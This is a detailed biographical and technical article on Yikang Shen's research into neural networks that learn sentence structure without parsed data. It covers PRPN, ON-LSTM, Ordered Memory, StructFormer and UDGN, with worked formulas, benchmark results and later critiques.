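# Yikang Shen: from syntactic structure at Mila to language models at IBM

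## Education, career and research question

Yikang Shen is a machine-learning researcher who works on neural networks for language. As a doctoral student at Mila, the artificial-intelligence institute in Montreal, and the Université de Montréal, he designed networks that recover the grammatical structure of sentences without training on parsed examples. One of these networks, the ON-LSTM, won a best paper award at the ICLR conference in 2019. He then joined IBM, where he co-wrote papers on aligning language models with few human labels and on training them cheaply. His work bears on an old dispute in artificial intelligence over how much structure a designer should build into a learning system and how much the system can learn from data alone.

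### From Beijing to Montreal

The computer-science bibliography dblp lists Shen's first papers in 2014. He co-wrote all his papers up to 2016 with Wenge Rong and Zhang Xiong, on practical subjects such as sentiment analysis and the behaviour of people who answer questions online. *Word Embedding Based Correlation Model for Question/Answer Matching* (Shen, Rong and colleagues, 2015) gives his address as the Sino-French Engineer School of Beihang University in Beijing. Rong and Xiong worked in Beihang's school of computer science.

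That paper deserves a closer look, because its weak point later became his subject. The task was to pick the right answer to a question on sites such as Yahoo! Answers. Good answers often share few words with their questions, so counting common words does not get far. The team gave each word a vector, a list of 500 numbers learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. They then learned a matrix M that shifts an answer word toward the question words it tends to accompany, and scored each pair of words by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

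C(q, a) = cos(v_q, M v_a)

The model scores each word in an answer by its best match in the question, then ranks answers by their average score. On travel questions with six candidate answers each, it ranked the right answer first 73.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the best older method. But the model ignores word order, so two phrases made of the same words get the same score even if they mean opposite things. When Shen and colleagues added a second network that took word order into account, the figure rose to 76.1%. They credited the gain to syntax, which is plausible, but the second network also added many more parameters, and they did not separate the two causes.

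Shen began his PhD in September 2016, according to his doctoral thesis, *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022). Aaron Courville supervised him. His first paper on learning syntax, *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*, came out in November 2017. For three years of the doctorate he was also a part-time intern at Microsoft Research, hosted by Alessandro Sordoni. A speaker's biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, also lists an internship at Google AI, without dates. That internship was probably around late 2020, when he published two papers with Yi Tay, Dara Bahri and Donald Metzler, all then at Google. One of them, *StructFormer*, builds grammar into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

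The thesis is dated June 13, 2022. Sarath Chandar chaired the jury, which included Courville and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. Alexander Rush was the external examiner, and François Lareau, a linguist, represented the dean.

The date of Shen's move to IBM is less certain, but it was most likely in late 2022 or early 2023. In October 2022, *Mixture of Attention Heads* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which reunited him with Rong and Xiong, still listed him at Mila and at WeChat AI, a unit of the Chinese company Tencent. Affiliations can lag behind a job change, however, since authors often credit the place where they did the work. His co-authors are not a safe guide either, because he had been publishing since 2021 with Chuang Gan of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. From May 2023, though, his co-authors also included David Cox, the lab's IBM director, and in May 2024 Shen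 co-wrote IBM's report on its Granite code models. According to the *MIT IBM Watson AI Lab 2023 2024 Annual Report* (2025), a significant part of the lab's research feeds into the Granite family, so his lab research and his work on Granite belong together.

Shen's profile on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, lists IBM and IBM Research among his organizations, and the newest paper on it dates from August 2024. His last documented affiliation is therefore with IBM, in the summer of 2024. Mila lists him as an alumnus and gives no current employer.

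### Mentors and co-authors

Shen writes in his acknowledgements that Courville let him stay in "a relatively niche field" and pushed his students to work with other professors and with researchers outside the university. Sordoni criticized his work and was "almost like a co-supervisor"; Shen trusted a piece of work only once he could answer Sordoni's questions about it. Both men came from machine learning, and Shen says he desperately needed the linguistic advice he got from Siva Reddy, a specialist in natural language processing. Shawn Tan could express complicated ideas in clear, rigorous equations. Zhouhan Lin helped him settle into the doctorate, and their joint papers on parsing in 2017 and 2018 led to the work in the thesis.

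In addition to its acknowledgements, the thesis lists what each person contributed to the four papers it draws together. Shen proposed the central idea of each paper, implemented all four models, and wrote most or much of the text. Tan ran the experiments on logical inference for the two papers of 2019, and the language-modelling and fine-tuning experiments for a 2022 paper on dependency structure. Sordoni co-supervised those three. Lin joined in the discussion and writing of one of them, *Ordered Memory*. Siyuan Zhou ran the experiments for the fourth paper, which is about robot-like agents rather than language. Reddy is not an author of any of the four, but he co-wrote a 2020 paper with Shen on a language model with a built-in parser.

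### Two ways to draw a sentence

Linguists have two main ways of describing how the words of a sentence hang together. Take "My sister reads old letters."

*Constituency structure* is the nesting of words into phrases, and of phrases into larger phrases. Brackets can show it as well as a tree can:

[ [My sister] [reads [old letters]] ]

"Old letters" is a phrase, or constituent, because it behaves as one unit that "them" could replace. It is part of a larger phrase, "reads old letters", which combines with "my sister" to make the sentence. A linguist identifies the subject and object by their positions, since the brackets don't label them. The object is the noun phrase inside the verb phrase, and the subject is the one outside it.

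*Dependency structure* links words directly instead of grouping them into phrases. Each word attaches to one other word, its head, except for a single root, which is usually the main verb.

| Word | Head | Function |
|---|---|---|
| My | sister | determiner |
| sister | reads | subject |
| reads | none (root) | main verb |
| old | letters | attribute |
| letters | reads | object |

Here the functions come first and determine the shape of the tree. The tree is also flatter because it has no node for "reads old letters". Shen notes that this suits languages with free word order, such as Czech or the Australian language Warlpiri, where the words of a phrase need not be adjacent.

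Shen treats a sentence's structure as a plan for computing its meaning. A small set of functions combines the meanings of single words step by step up the syntax tree to produce the meaning of the whole sentence. If the plan is separate from the functions, the system can apply the same functions to a sentence whose structure it has never seen. Shen saw this as a remedy for some weaknesses of deep learning, especially its trouble with unfamiliar combinations and very long inputs.

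### Learning structure from a different task

A network that gets no parse trees has to learn from something else, and for Shen that was mostly language modelling. A *language model* assigns a probability to a sequence of words. The usual kind works from left to right, predicting each word from those before it, and multiplies the results:

P(w₁, …, w_m) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_m | w₁, …, w_{m−1})

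*Perplexity* measures how badly the model does this. It is the probability of the text raised to the power −1/m, where m is the number of words. If a model gives each of the five words in the example a probability of 1/100, the sentence has a probability of one in ten billion and a perplexity of 100, which is equivalent to a choice among 100 equally likely words at each step. A *masked* language model instead predicts hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. This gives no simple probability for the whole sentence, but it is a good way to train a network before adapting it to other tasks.

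Language models train on unlabeled text, and sentence structure should help them predict words. In "the letters in the drawer are old", the choice between "is" and "are" depends on "letters", although "drawer" is closer. A network with the right design might therefore learn something like grammar just by being trained to lower its perplexity.

The thesis calls "the right design" an *inductive bias*, an assumption that a designer builds into a learning system to make it prefer some solutions over others. Shen's example is the convolutional network for images. It applies the same small filter at every position because its designer assumes that an edge looks the same wherever it occurs, but the network learns what the filters should detect. Shen wanted the equivalent for syntax. His bias toward constituency structure has different units of the network handle long-term and short-term information,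 since a clause lasts longer than a phrase inside it. His bias toward dependency structure pushes each word toward having exactly one head.

Both are soft versions of the linguist's rule. Networks learn by many small adjustments, and a yes-or-no decision about whether "old" attaches to "letters" can't be adjusted slightly. So this kind of network assigns probabilities, such as 0.8 to "letters" and 0.1 to "reads", and training changes them. The most probable choices then determine a definite tree.

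Recovering sentence structure in this way, without training on sentences whose structure people have marked, is called *unsupervised parsing*. To score the network, researchers compare its output with a treebank, a collection of sentences that experts have parsed by hand. The standard English treebank is the Penn Treebank, and its usual test sentences come from the *Wall Street Journal*. For constituency structure, the score is F1, which combines the share of the network's phrases that appear in the expert tree with the share of the expert's phrases that the network found. For dependency structure, it is the share of words with the correct head. A more lenient version also accepts a link that joins the right two words in the wrong direction.

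### Why not train on human parse trees?

In the thesis, Shen asks whether a network can be built that finds syntactic structure by itself. Early on, Shen gives three replies to the obvious objection that nobody needs such a network because treebanks exist and parsers trained on them are very accurate.

The first argument is about coverage. A parser trained on the Penn Treebank does markedly worse on other genres and subjects, and fails on other languages. Treebanks now exist for several languages and domains, but each takes years of expert work, and most languages have none. The argument is strong for Warlpiri but weaker for English, the language of the thesis's main parsing tests.

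Shen then extends the same idea beyond language. Images have parts within parts, and a robot's task breaks down into subtasks, but most such fields have no agreed way to mark the structure, so a method that depends on labelled trees has nothing to train on. In the fifth chapter of his thesis, he supports this with an experiment in which an artificial agent watches demonstrations of tasks such as making a bridge, with no marks to show where one step ends and the next begins. The agent learns to split the demonstrations into reusable skills such as getting wood and getting iron. A researcher then freezes those skills and trains only a new controller to combine them for a new task.

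His third reply is that a treebank fixes one convention, while the most useful structure seems to vary with the task. He points to work showing that language models shift toward a structure that suits a particular task better when researchers fine-tune them for it. This may be the most interesting of the three replies, but it raises a problem for his own experiments. If no convention is uniquely right, agreement with the Penn Treebank is a doubtful measure of success, since a network could find a good structure and still score badly. Shen saw an example on a task with logical formulas, where separate training runs of the same model produced different trees, all of them valid ways to compute the correct answer.

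Shen also worked on supervised parsing, publishing a constituency parser in 2018 with Lin, Sordoni, Courville and others. Two years later he co-wrote a paper, with Wenyu Du as first author, on a language model that learned to predict words and expert parse trees at the same time. According to the abstract on Mila's page, the expert trees lowered the model's perplexity on English and Chinese treebanks and improved the trees it induced. Since good annotation helps, his case for doing without it is strongest where none exists.

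## The ON-LSTM, a recurrent network that learns phrase structure

The ON-LSTM is based on an idea that Shen and his co-authors introduced in 2017, that a row of numbers can describe a phrase tree. Each gap between two adjacent words gets one number, its *syntactic distance*, and a larger number marks a higher split in the tree. For "My sister reads old letters", the numbers could be 1, 3, 2, 1. The sentence splits first at the 3, before "reads", and then at the 2, between "reads" and "old letters". Only the ranking of the numbers by size matters, so 0.2, 9, 4, 0.3 describes the same tree. Unlike brackets, the numbers can change gradually during training.

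### Two parsers built on distances

Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*, put the distances inside a language model called PRPN (Parsing-Reading-Predict Network). A small network takes in a word and the few words before it, and outputs a distance d for the gap in front of that word. The distances then limit how far back the model can reach for information. For the current word t and each earlier word j, the model computes

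α_j = (hardtanh(τ(d_t − d_j)) + 1) / 2

where hardtanh cuts values off at −1 and 1, and τ sets how sharp the comparison is. The result is near 1 if the current gap is larger than the gap before word j, and near 0 if it is smaller. The model's access to an earlier word i is the product α_{i+1} × … × α_{t−1}, so one large gap shuts off everything in front of it. At "letters", the model can use "old" and nothing earlier. At "reads", it can use the whole sentence so far. Training adjusts the distances because they affect how well the model predicts the next word.

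PRPN reached a perplexity of 61.98 on the Penn Treebank, against 65.81 for the team's own two-layer LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time. Removing the part that computes distances raised perplexity to 64.42. The team tested parsing on WSJ10, the 7,422 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of at most ten words. PRPN scored an F1 of 70.0, compared with 61.7 for a purely right-branching tree, which splits off the first word, then the second, and so on.

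However, Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018) found in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* that Shen's team had trained the model on the sentences in the parsing test (though without their trees) and had tuned its parsing version on what was effectively the test set. When they reran Shen's code with a proper split, the result held up. The version tuned only for language modelling did best, scoring 70.5 on WSJ10. They called PRPN the first clear success for neural networks that learn trees while training on another task.

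Shen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Straight to the Tree*, used distances for an ordinary supervised parser. They converted every tree in the treebank into distances and trained a network to put the gaps in the right order. The penalty for a pair of gaps i and j is

max(0, 1 − sign(d_i − d_j)(d̂_i − d̂_j))

where d is the true distance and d̂ the predicted one. It vanishes once the two predictions are in the right order and at least 1 apart. The network predicts all the distances at once, so an early mistake can't spoil later decisions, as it can in a parser that builds its tree step by step. The parser's F1 was 91.8 on the Penn Treebank, within a point of the best comparable systems, and 86.5 on the Chinese Treebank, then the best result for a single model.

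### Memory in an ordinary LSTM

PRPN's designers described it as complicated to build and train. For his next unsupervised model, Shen put the tree structure in the memory of an LSTM (long short-term memory) network.

An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, the cell state c, from each word to the next. Each position in the list is a neuron. At every step the network computes three gates, which are lists of values between 0 and 1, from the new word x_t and its own previous output h_{t−1}. The forget gate, for example, is

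f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)

where training sets W, U and b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The input gate i_t and the output gate o_t have the same form. The network also computes new content ĉ_t, and then updates its memory and output:

c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ ĉ_t

h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)

The circle stands for elementwise multiplication. A forget value of 0 erases what a neuron stores, and a value of 1 keeps it. Each neuron has its own gate values, so the design doesn't make any group of neurons hold information longer than another.

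### Ordering the neurons

When a clause ends, every phrase inside it ends too. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Neurons*, applied this rule to the network's memory by ranking its neurons. High-ranking neurons are meant to hold long-lasting information, such as the state of the whole sentence, and low-ranking ones to hold information about short phrases. When the network erases a neuron's contents, it must also erase those of every neuron ranked below it.

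The device that enforces the ranking is a function called cumax, the cumulative sum of a softmax:

cumax(z) = cumsum(softmax(z))

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Here, each is the probability that the boundary between the neurons to erase and the neurons to keep lies at a particular neuron. Suppose softmax gives (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) for four neurons, listed from lowest rank to highest. The running totals are (0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0). Each total is the probability that the boundary lies at or below that neuron, in which case the neuron is kept. Running totals never fall, so a higher-ranking neuron always gets at least as much protection as a lower one. Cumax is a soft version of a strict yes-or-no gate, which in this example would be (0, 1, 1, 1).

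The ON-LSTM adds two such gates to the ordinary ones. With capital letters for these master gates, the formulas are:

F_t = cumax(W_F x_t + U_F h_{t−1} + b_F)

I_t = 1 − cumax(W_I x_t + U_I h_{t−1} + b_I)

The master forget gate F rises with rank, while the master input gate I falls. New words therefore go into the low-ranking neurons first, and reach the high-ranking ones only if they matter for longer. The overlap of the two gates marks phrases that began before the current word and are still open. Inside the overlap the ordinary gates f and i make the finer decisions, and outside it the master gates act alone:

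ω_t = F_t ∘ I_t

f′_t = f_t ∘ ω_t + (F_t − ω_t)

i′_t = i_t ∘ ω_t + (I_t − ω_t)

c_t = f′_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i′_t ∘ ĉ_t

To continue the example, suppose that the master input gate is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.0) and that the ordinary gates are all 0.5.

| Neuron | F | I | Overlap ω | Old content kept, f′ | New content written, i′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest rank) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.855 |
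| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.855 | 0.055 |
| 4 (highest rank) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first neuron now holds mostly the new word, the second holds a mixture, and the fourth is unchanged. In the team's main language model, which had 1,150 neurons per layer, each master value controlled a block of ten neurons. The added components increased the parameter count only from 24 million to 25 million.

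### From forgetting to a tree

To get a tree out of the trained network, Shen and colleagues measured how much it forgets at each word. They used the expected position of the boundary, which in the example is

1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.2

(The paper's shortcut, the number of neurons minus the sum of F, gives 1.2. It counts the neurons erased, which is always one fewer, so the ranking of the words stays the same.) A high value suggests that a large phrase has just ended, so the value serves as the syntactic distance for the gap before the word.

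Suppose that the values are 1.4 for "sister", 3.3 for "reads", 2.2 for "old" and 1.5 for "letters". The largest belongs to "reads", so the procedure splits the sentence there. It then repeats the step inside each part until only single words remain:

[ [My sister] [reads [old letters]] ]

This is the right tree. The procedure, which comes from PRPN, splits at the largest value and also separates the word after the split from everything that follows. "Reads" is therefore separated from "old letters" whatever the value for "old" is. Later criticism focused mainly on this detail.

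### What the experiments found

The team first tested the ON-LSTM on word prediction, using the Penn Treebank. They copied the set-up of AWD-LSTM, a strong three-layer LSTM, and changed little except the memory update and some dropout settings, which they tuned by hand. Test perplexity fell from 57.3 to 56.17, a modest gain, but the two models were nearly the same size.

They then extracted trees from the same trained model and compared them with the expert trees. Each layer of the network gives its own set of distances. The scores in the table are averages over five training runs.

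| Source of the trees | F1 on WSJ10 | F1 on the WSJ test set |
|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, first layer | 35.2 | 20.0 |
| ON-LSTM, second layer | 65.1 | 47.7 |
| ON-LSTM, third layer | 54.0 | 36.6 |
| PRPN, as rerun by Htut and colleagues | 70.5 | 37.4 |
| Random trees | 31.7 | 18.4 |
| Right-branching trees | 56.6 | 39.8 |

The second layer did best by a wide margin, and the first hardly beat random trees. Shen and colleagues suggest that the outer layers are too focused on local information, since one receives the words directly and the other makes the predictions. That is reasonable, but choosing the second layer requires comparing the results with expert trees, which introduces a little supervision. PRPN kept its lead on short sentences, but the ON-LSTM was ten points ahead on the full test set, which has sentences of all lengths. The ON-LSTM also found 55.4% of the prepositional phrases,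 compared with 24.4% for PRPN.

The ten-point lead is less certain than it looks, because the PRPN scores come from Htut and colleagues, who gave right-branching trees a score of only 16.5 on the same test set, not 39.8. The two teams probably scored trees differently, perhaps in how they handled punctuation. PRPN does far better than this baseline, which involves no learning, if the baseline is 16.5, but worse if it is 39.8. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019), which also found PRPN strong, notes that set-ups vary so widely that models are hard to compare across papers.

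The ON-LSTM had mixed results on tests of grammar. The team trained an ON-LSTM and a plain LSTM on 90 million words of Wikipedia, then tested them on pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. The plain LSTM scored higher on all five tests of agreement between a subject and a nearby verb, typically by a small margin such as 0.92 to 0.89. The ON-LSTM scored higher on the three in which a relative clause stood between subject and verb, for example by 0.66 to 0.60. But when that clause had its own subject, the ON-LSTM's best score was 0.57, not much above guessing. Results for words such as "ever", which need a negative in the right place, varied widely for both models. Over all 19 tests, the plain LSTM scored higher on ten and the ON-LSTM on eight,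 with one tie. The team's summary, that the ON-LSTM is better over long distances and the LSTM over short ones, fits the agreement tests but not all the others.

The ON-LSTM did better than a plain LSTM on a logic task, in which a network reads two formulas built from six variables and the operators "and", "or" and "not", and has to name the relation between them, such as equivalence or contradiction. The team trained the networks on formulas with up to six operators and tested them on longer ones. *Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ON-LSTM got 91% right with seven operators, compared with 88% for the plain LSTM. With twelve operators, the scores were 75% and 69%.

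The same paper includes a harder test, in which the team removed certain combinations from the training data. When they held out formulas in which "and" comes directly before "not a", the plain LSTM scored 84% and the ON-LSTM 70%. On two broader exclusions, the ON-LSTM led by three points and by one. Ordered neurons thus helped with length but did little for unfamiliar combinations, the other weakness that Shen hoped grammatical structure would fix.

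### The ICLR award

The programme of ICLR (2019) lists *Ordered Neurons* as one of two best papers and schedules its talk for May 9. The other best paper was on the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which is about small networks hidden inside large ones. The conference received 1,591 submissions and chose 24 for talks, according to the technology news site Synced (2019).

Shen and Tan are equal first authors. Shen writes in the thesis that his idea for the paper came out of discussions in which Tan was intensively involved. Tan also wrote the review of earlier work, and Shen ran every experiment except the one on logic.

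### Does the splitting rule favour English?

A few months after the award, three DeepMind researchers published a serious challenge, *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019). They trained an ordinary two-layer LSTM without ordered neurons, added up its forget-gate values at each word, and fed the sums to Shen's tree-building procedure. The plain network scored 60.1 on WSJ10 and 47.0 on the full test set, compared with 65.1 and 47.7 for the ON-LSTM. It was also the better language model, with a test perplexity of 54.6. Heavy tuning explains part of that, so the ON-LSTM's gain over AWD-LSTM still has some value. But the nearly equal scores on the full test set make it hard to attribute the trees to ordered neurons.

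Their second objection concerns the procedure itself. Consider "My sister reads letters aloud", and suppose that the right tree groups "reads letters" before adding "aloud":

[ [My sister] [[reads letters] aloud] ]

No set of distances can produce this tree. Splitting off "my sister" requires the distance for "reads" to be the largest, and the rule then separates "reads" from "letters aloud". This is the only one of the 14 binary trees for a five-word sentence that the rule cannot produce, but the share of such trees grows with sentence length. For ten words, the rule can produce 2,327 of the 4,862 trees, according to the sequence of counts that Dyer and colleagues identify.

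The rule is also biased toward right-branching trees. If the distances are random, a phrase at the end of a sentence is twice as likely to appear in the tree as one of the same length at the beginning. English tends to branch to the right, so this bias raises the rule's scores on English. When Dyer and colleagues reversed the rule, biasing it toward left-branching trees, the plain LSTM's score on the full test set fell from 47.0 to 33.8.

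The rightward rule explains only part of the ON-LSTM's score. With random distances, the rule scores 19.9 on the full test set, while trees drawn evenly from all the possibilities score 18.3. That 1.6-point advantage is too small to explain the network's 47.7, so the forgetting values must carry information about phrases. But the reversal suggests that much of this information helps only when the rule suits the language. This is a problem for Shen's best argument for unsupervised parsing, which was about languages without treebanks. Some of those languages branch to the left, as Japanese does, and without a treebank nobody can check which rule works.

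Dyer and colleagues propose scoring the gaps between words, or whole phrases, rather than single words. Shen's supervised parser of 2018 already scored gaps and could build any binary tree. But it is hard to find a number inside an ordinary language model that corresponds to a gap as naturally as forgetting corresponds to a word. In his 2022 thesis, Shen defines syntactic distance by gaps and prints the unbiased procedure, but he still uses the old rule for the ON-LSTM's trees, and his chapter on the model does not discuss the criticism. The wider problem of branching bias has persisted since the ON-LSTM. *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024) reports that unsupervised parsers of different designs agree less with one another than separately trained copies of one design do, and takes this as a sign that each design has its own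 branching bias. It proposes combining several parsers so that their biases offset one another.

### Ordered Memory

Later in 2019, Shen, Tan and others replaced the ranked neurons with ranked memory slots, each of which holds a vector for a whole phrase. The new network, Ordered Memory, works like a soft version of a stack. When a word arrives, the network selects a slot for it, and running totals of probabilities, as in cumax, control what is erased and written. A new component, the gated recursive cell, then merges smaller phrases into larger ones. The team tested the network on ListOps, a set of nested expressions such as [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], whose answer is 9. Ordered Memory got 99.97% right and recovered the nesting perfectly, while a plain LSTM scored 71.5%. Accuracy dropped to 63.1% when an older merging function replaced the new cell, so the ordering alone does not explain the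 success. *Ordered Memory Baselines* (2023) reproduced the ListOps result with 99.93% accuracy. On the logic task with twelve operators, Shen and colleagues reported 92% for Ordered Memory, compared with 75% for the ON-LSTM. Ordered Memory also reached 94% on the held-out combination where the plain LSTM had beaten the ON-LSTM with 84%.

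## StructFormer and grammar inside the transformer

By 2020 the transformer had replaced the LSTM as the usual network for language, and Shen began to look for grammar there. A transformer has no memory that passes from one word to the next. It relies on *self-attention*: for each word, the network scores every word in the text for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from all the words in those proportions. In the notation of Shen's thesis,

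Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The scores come from comparing a "query" vector in Q with the "key" vectors in K. V holds the information to be mixed, and d is the length of the vectors. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel. They are usually called attention heads, but the thesis also calls them "channels", which avoids confusion with the heads of dependency structure.

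In a transformer, any word can draw on any other. *StructFormer* (Shen, Tay and colleagues, 2021) restricts this so that each word draws mainly on its grammatical head and on the words that depend on it. The first version (2020) came from Shen's internship at Google. The dependency model in his thesis grew out of it, although it is not one of the four papers on which he built the thesis.

### From distances and heights to attention

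StructFormer begins with a small parser network that gives each gap between words a syntactic distance, as PRPN did, and each word a *syntactic height*. The closer a word is to the root of the dependency structure, the larger its height. Together, the distances and heights determine a complete dependency tree. The heights identify the head of each phrase, and the distances are needed to tell whether a word such as "old" attaches to a word on its left or on its right.

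"My sister reads old letters" has the same invented distances as before (1, 3, 2 and 1), and therefore the same phrase tree. The head of each phrase is the word with the greatest height. Every word then attaches to the head of the smallest phrase that contains it and is headed by a different word.

| Word | Height (invented) | Smallest phrase with another head | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0.5 | My sister | sister |
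| sister | 2.0 | the whole sentence | reads |
| reads | 4.0 | none | none (root) |
| old | 0.6 | old letters | letters |
| letters | 1.5 | reads old letters | reads |

During training the network uses probabilities instead of this strict rule. For each word i, it estimates how likely each phrase is to be the relevant one. Within a phrase, a softmax over the heights gives each word's chance of being the head. The probability that word i attaches to word j is then

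p(j | i) = Σ P(phrase | i) × P(j is the head of the phrase)

where the sum runs over all the possible phrases. Suppose that for "letters" the network gives a probability of 0.8 to "reads old letters" and 0.2 to the whole sentence. With the heights in the table, "reads" has a 0.896 chance of heading the first and a 0.781 chance of heading the second. The probability that "letters" attaches to "reads" is therefore 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.781, or about 0.87. For "sister" it is only 0.02.

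StructFormer uses these probabilities to limit attention. It replaces the softmax over words with a separate value between 0 and 1 for each pair, and multiplies that value by a weighted sum of p(j | i) and p(i | j). Each channel can learn its own weights, so one can specialize in heads and another in dependents. In a channel that uses only heads, if "reads" and "sister" are both 0.9 relevant to "letters", their final weights are about 0.79 and 0.02. More distant words can still influence each other through successive layers. For example, "old" can pass information to "letters" in one layer, and "letters" can pass it to "reads" in the next.

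The only training task is masked language modelling. Every step is differentiable, so training on a wrong guess about a hidden word makes small corrections to the parser as well as the rest of the network. If the parser links the wrong words, the network loses useful clues about the hidden words, and perplexity rises.

### Parsing scores and the model in the thesis

On the full *Wall Street Journal* test set, *StructFormer* reached an F1 of 54.0 for phrases, compared with 47.7 for the ON-LSTM and 39.8 for purely right-branching trees. It assigns distances to the gaps between words rather than to the words themselves, so Dyer and colleagues' objection to the ON-LSTM's splitting rule doesn't apply.

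StructFormer also chose the correct head for 46.2% of words. The Dependency Model with Valence, a probabilistic grammar from 2004 that was the standard method, scored 35.8%, and the best model based on it scored 47.9%. On the lenient measure, StructFormer scored 61.6%, compared with 56.1% for the best earlier system with a reported score. So it was good at finding which two words belong together, but often picked the wrong one as the head.

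The thesis instead uses the UDGN, the model from *Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2022). Its parser, a two-way LSTM, estimates the probability p(j | i) that word i depends on word j, without first finding phrases. The network then computes the probability of a link in either direction, p(j | i) + p(i | j) − p(j | i) × p(i | j), so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.82. This value limits how much information passes between the two words. The network's channels compete to carry that information, in the hope that each will specialize in one grammatical function, and gates filter what arrives according to the receiving word. The UDGN found the correct head for 49.9% of words, the best score in the comparison, but its lenient score of 61.8% was almost the same as StructFormer's. Without the competition, the first score fell to 40.4%, and without the gates, it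 fell to 26.1%. The improvement in predicting direction is fragile, since Shen found that the strict score varied widely with the size of the training corpus while the lenient score stayed stable. He suggests that the choice of direction may be arbitrary, because the network uses only undirected links.

Shen's team also compared both models with an ordinary transformer on masked language modelling. They trained the models on the Penn Treebank and on three larger samples of the *Wall Street Journal*. The table gives perplexity on the hidden words, which cannot be compared with the left-to-right figures for PRPN and the ON-LSTM. The last three rows share a test set and a vocabulary.

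| Training text | Transformer | StructFormer | UDGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 1 million words | 68.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| 5 million words | 44.6 | 43.1 | 40.2 |
| 14 million words | 22.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| 42 million words | 17.0 | 16.8 | 19.7 |

The UDGN is clearly ahead in the first two rows and clearly behind in the last. One would expect this of an inductive bias that makes up for missing data. Assuming that each word has one head helps when the model has only a million words to learn from, but with 42 million the transformer can learn which words matter to one another, and the assumption may get in the way. Shen and colleagues also point to a result in the UDGN's favour. After fine-tuning on judgements of how similar in meaning two sentences are, it averaged 76.8 on seven tests and the transformer 69.1, although both had trained on the largest sample. The structure may therefore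 produce more useful sentence representations even where it makes word prediction worse.

### A second look in 2025

In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) retrained both networks on much more text. They added an ordinary transformer as a baseline and a third structural model, the Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer (GPST), which builds phrase trees and generates text from left to right. Each English model had about 15 million parameters and trained on about 85 million words. They trained each structural model three times from different random starting points to see whether the structures were stable.

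Networks with the same design and the same data produced noticeably different structures, which also had little in common with standard grammar. The three StructFormers agreed with an automatic parser on the heads of 14% to 26% of words, and the UDGN on about 20%. StructFormer chose an adjacent word as the head 80% to 86% of the time. GPST did better at its own task, with an F1 of about 40 for phrases.

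These scores are far below the original 46.2% and 49.9%, but the tests differ in several ways. Arps and colleagues scored the models against a parser's output instead of expert trees, split rare words into pieces, and used a later version of StructFormer with the parser in the middle of the network. They also took the most probable head for each word without making sure the result was a tree. That last difference probably matters little, since the same shortcut raised the UDGN's score from 49.9% to 52.7% in Shen's own tests. The original scores may well be right for a million words of newspaper text without punctuation, but they don't hold for a larger and more varied collection.

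Arps and colleagues also tested grammar directly with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie". The ordinary transformer preferred the grammatical sentence 76.3% of the time, StructFormer 73.5%, GPST 72.4% and the UDGN 69.8%. The transformer beat StructFormer in 11 of the 12 grammar categories and the UDGN in 11, and it had lower perplexity than either. These results weaken the claim that built-in dependency structure improves a language model, at least for English at this scale.

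One of Shen's models, the UDGN, did better on artificial languages. Arps and colleagues trained small networks on strings of nested brackets, whose correct structure is known exactly. With 64 types of bracket, the UDGN linked brackets to their partners with 72% to 84% accuracy. StructFormer scored under 8% because it spread its probabilities almost evenly over many candidates. In another language, some brackets could match more than one type, much as "fish" can be singular or plural. There the UDGN beat the transformer by 8.8 points at telling well-formed strings from strings with two brackets swapped, and GPST did better still. Arps, Kallmeyer and Sajjad (2026), in *Minimal Pairs and Formal Language Models*, add that all the models had trouble, to different degrees, when the matching brackets were far apart. The UDGN's bias thus helps when the data follow a strict rule of nesting, but English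 grammar is less regular.

Nobody had built grammar into the transformer, so its good result on English also needs an explanation. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues trained transformers on artificial datasets with several objectives. Language modelling consistently produced rules based on sentence structure, while many other objectives did not. This suggests that language modelling, which Shen used to train his parsers, already pushes an ordinary transformer toward hierarchical rules.

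### Did deep learning level off?

Shen wrote the thesis partly because he believed ordinary deep learning was nearing its limits. In 2022 he wrote that "the improvement curve for predictive power is leveling off" despite exponential growth in computing power, which suggested a cap on what networks without built-in structure could do. He gave no figures for this. The weaknesses he listed included trouble with new combinations and very long inputs, an enormous need for data and computation, and decisions that nobody can explain.

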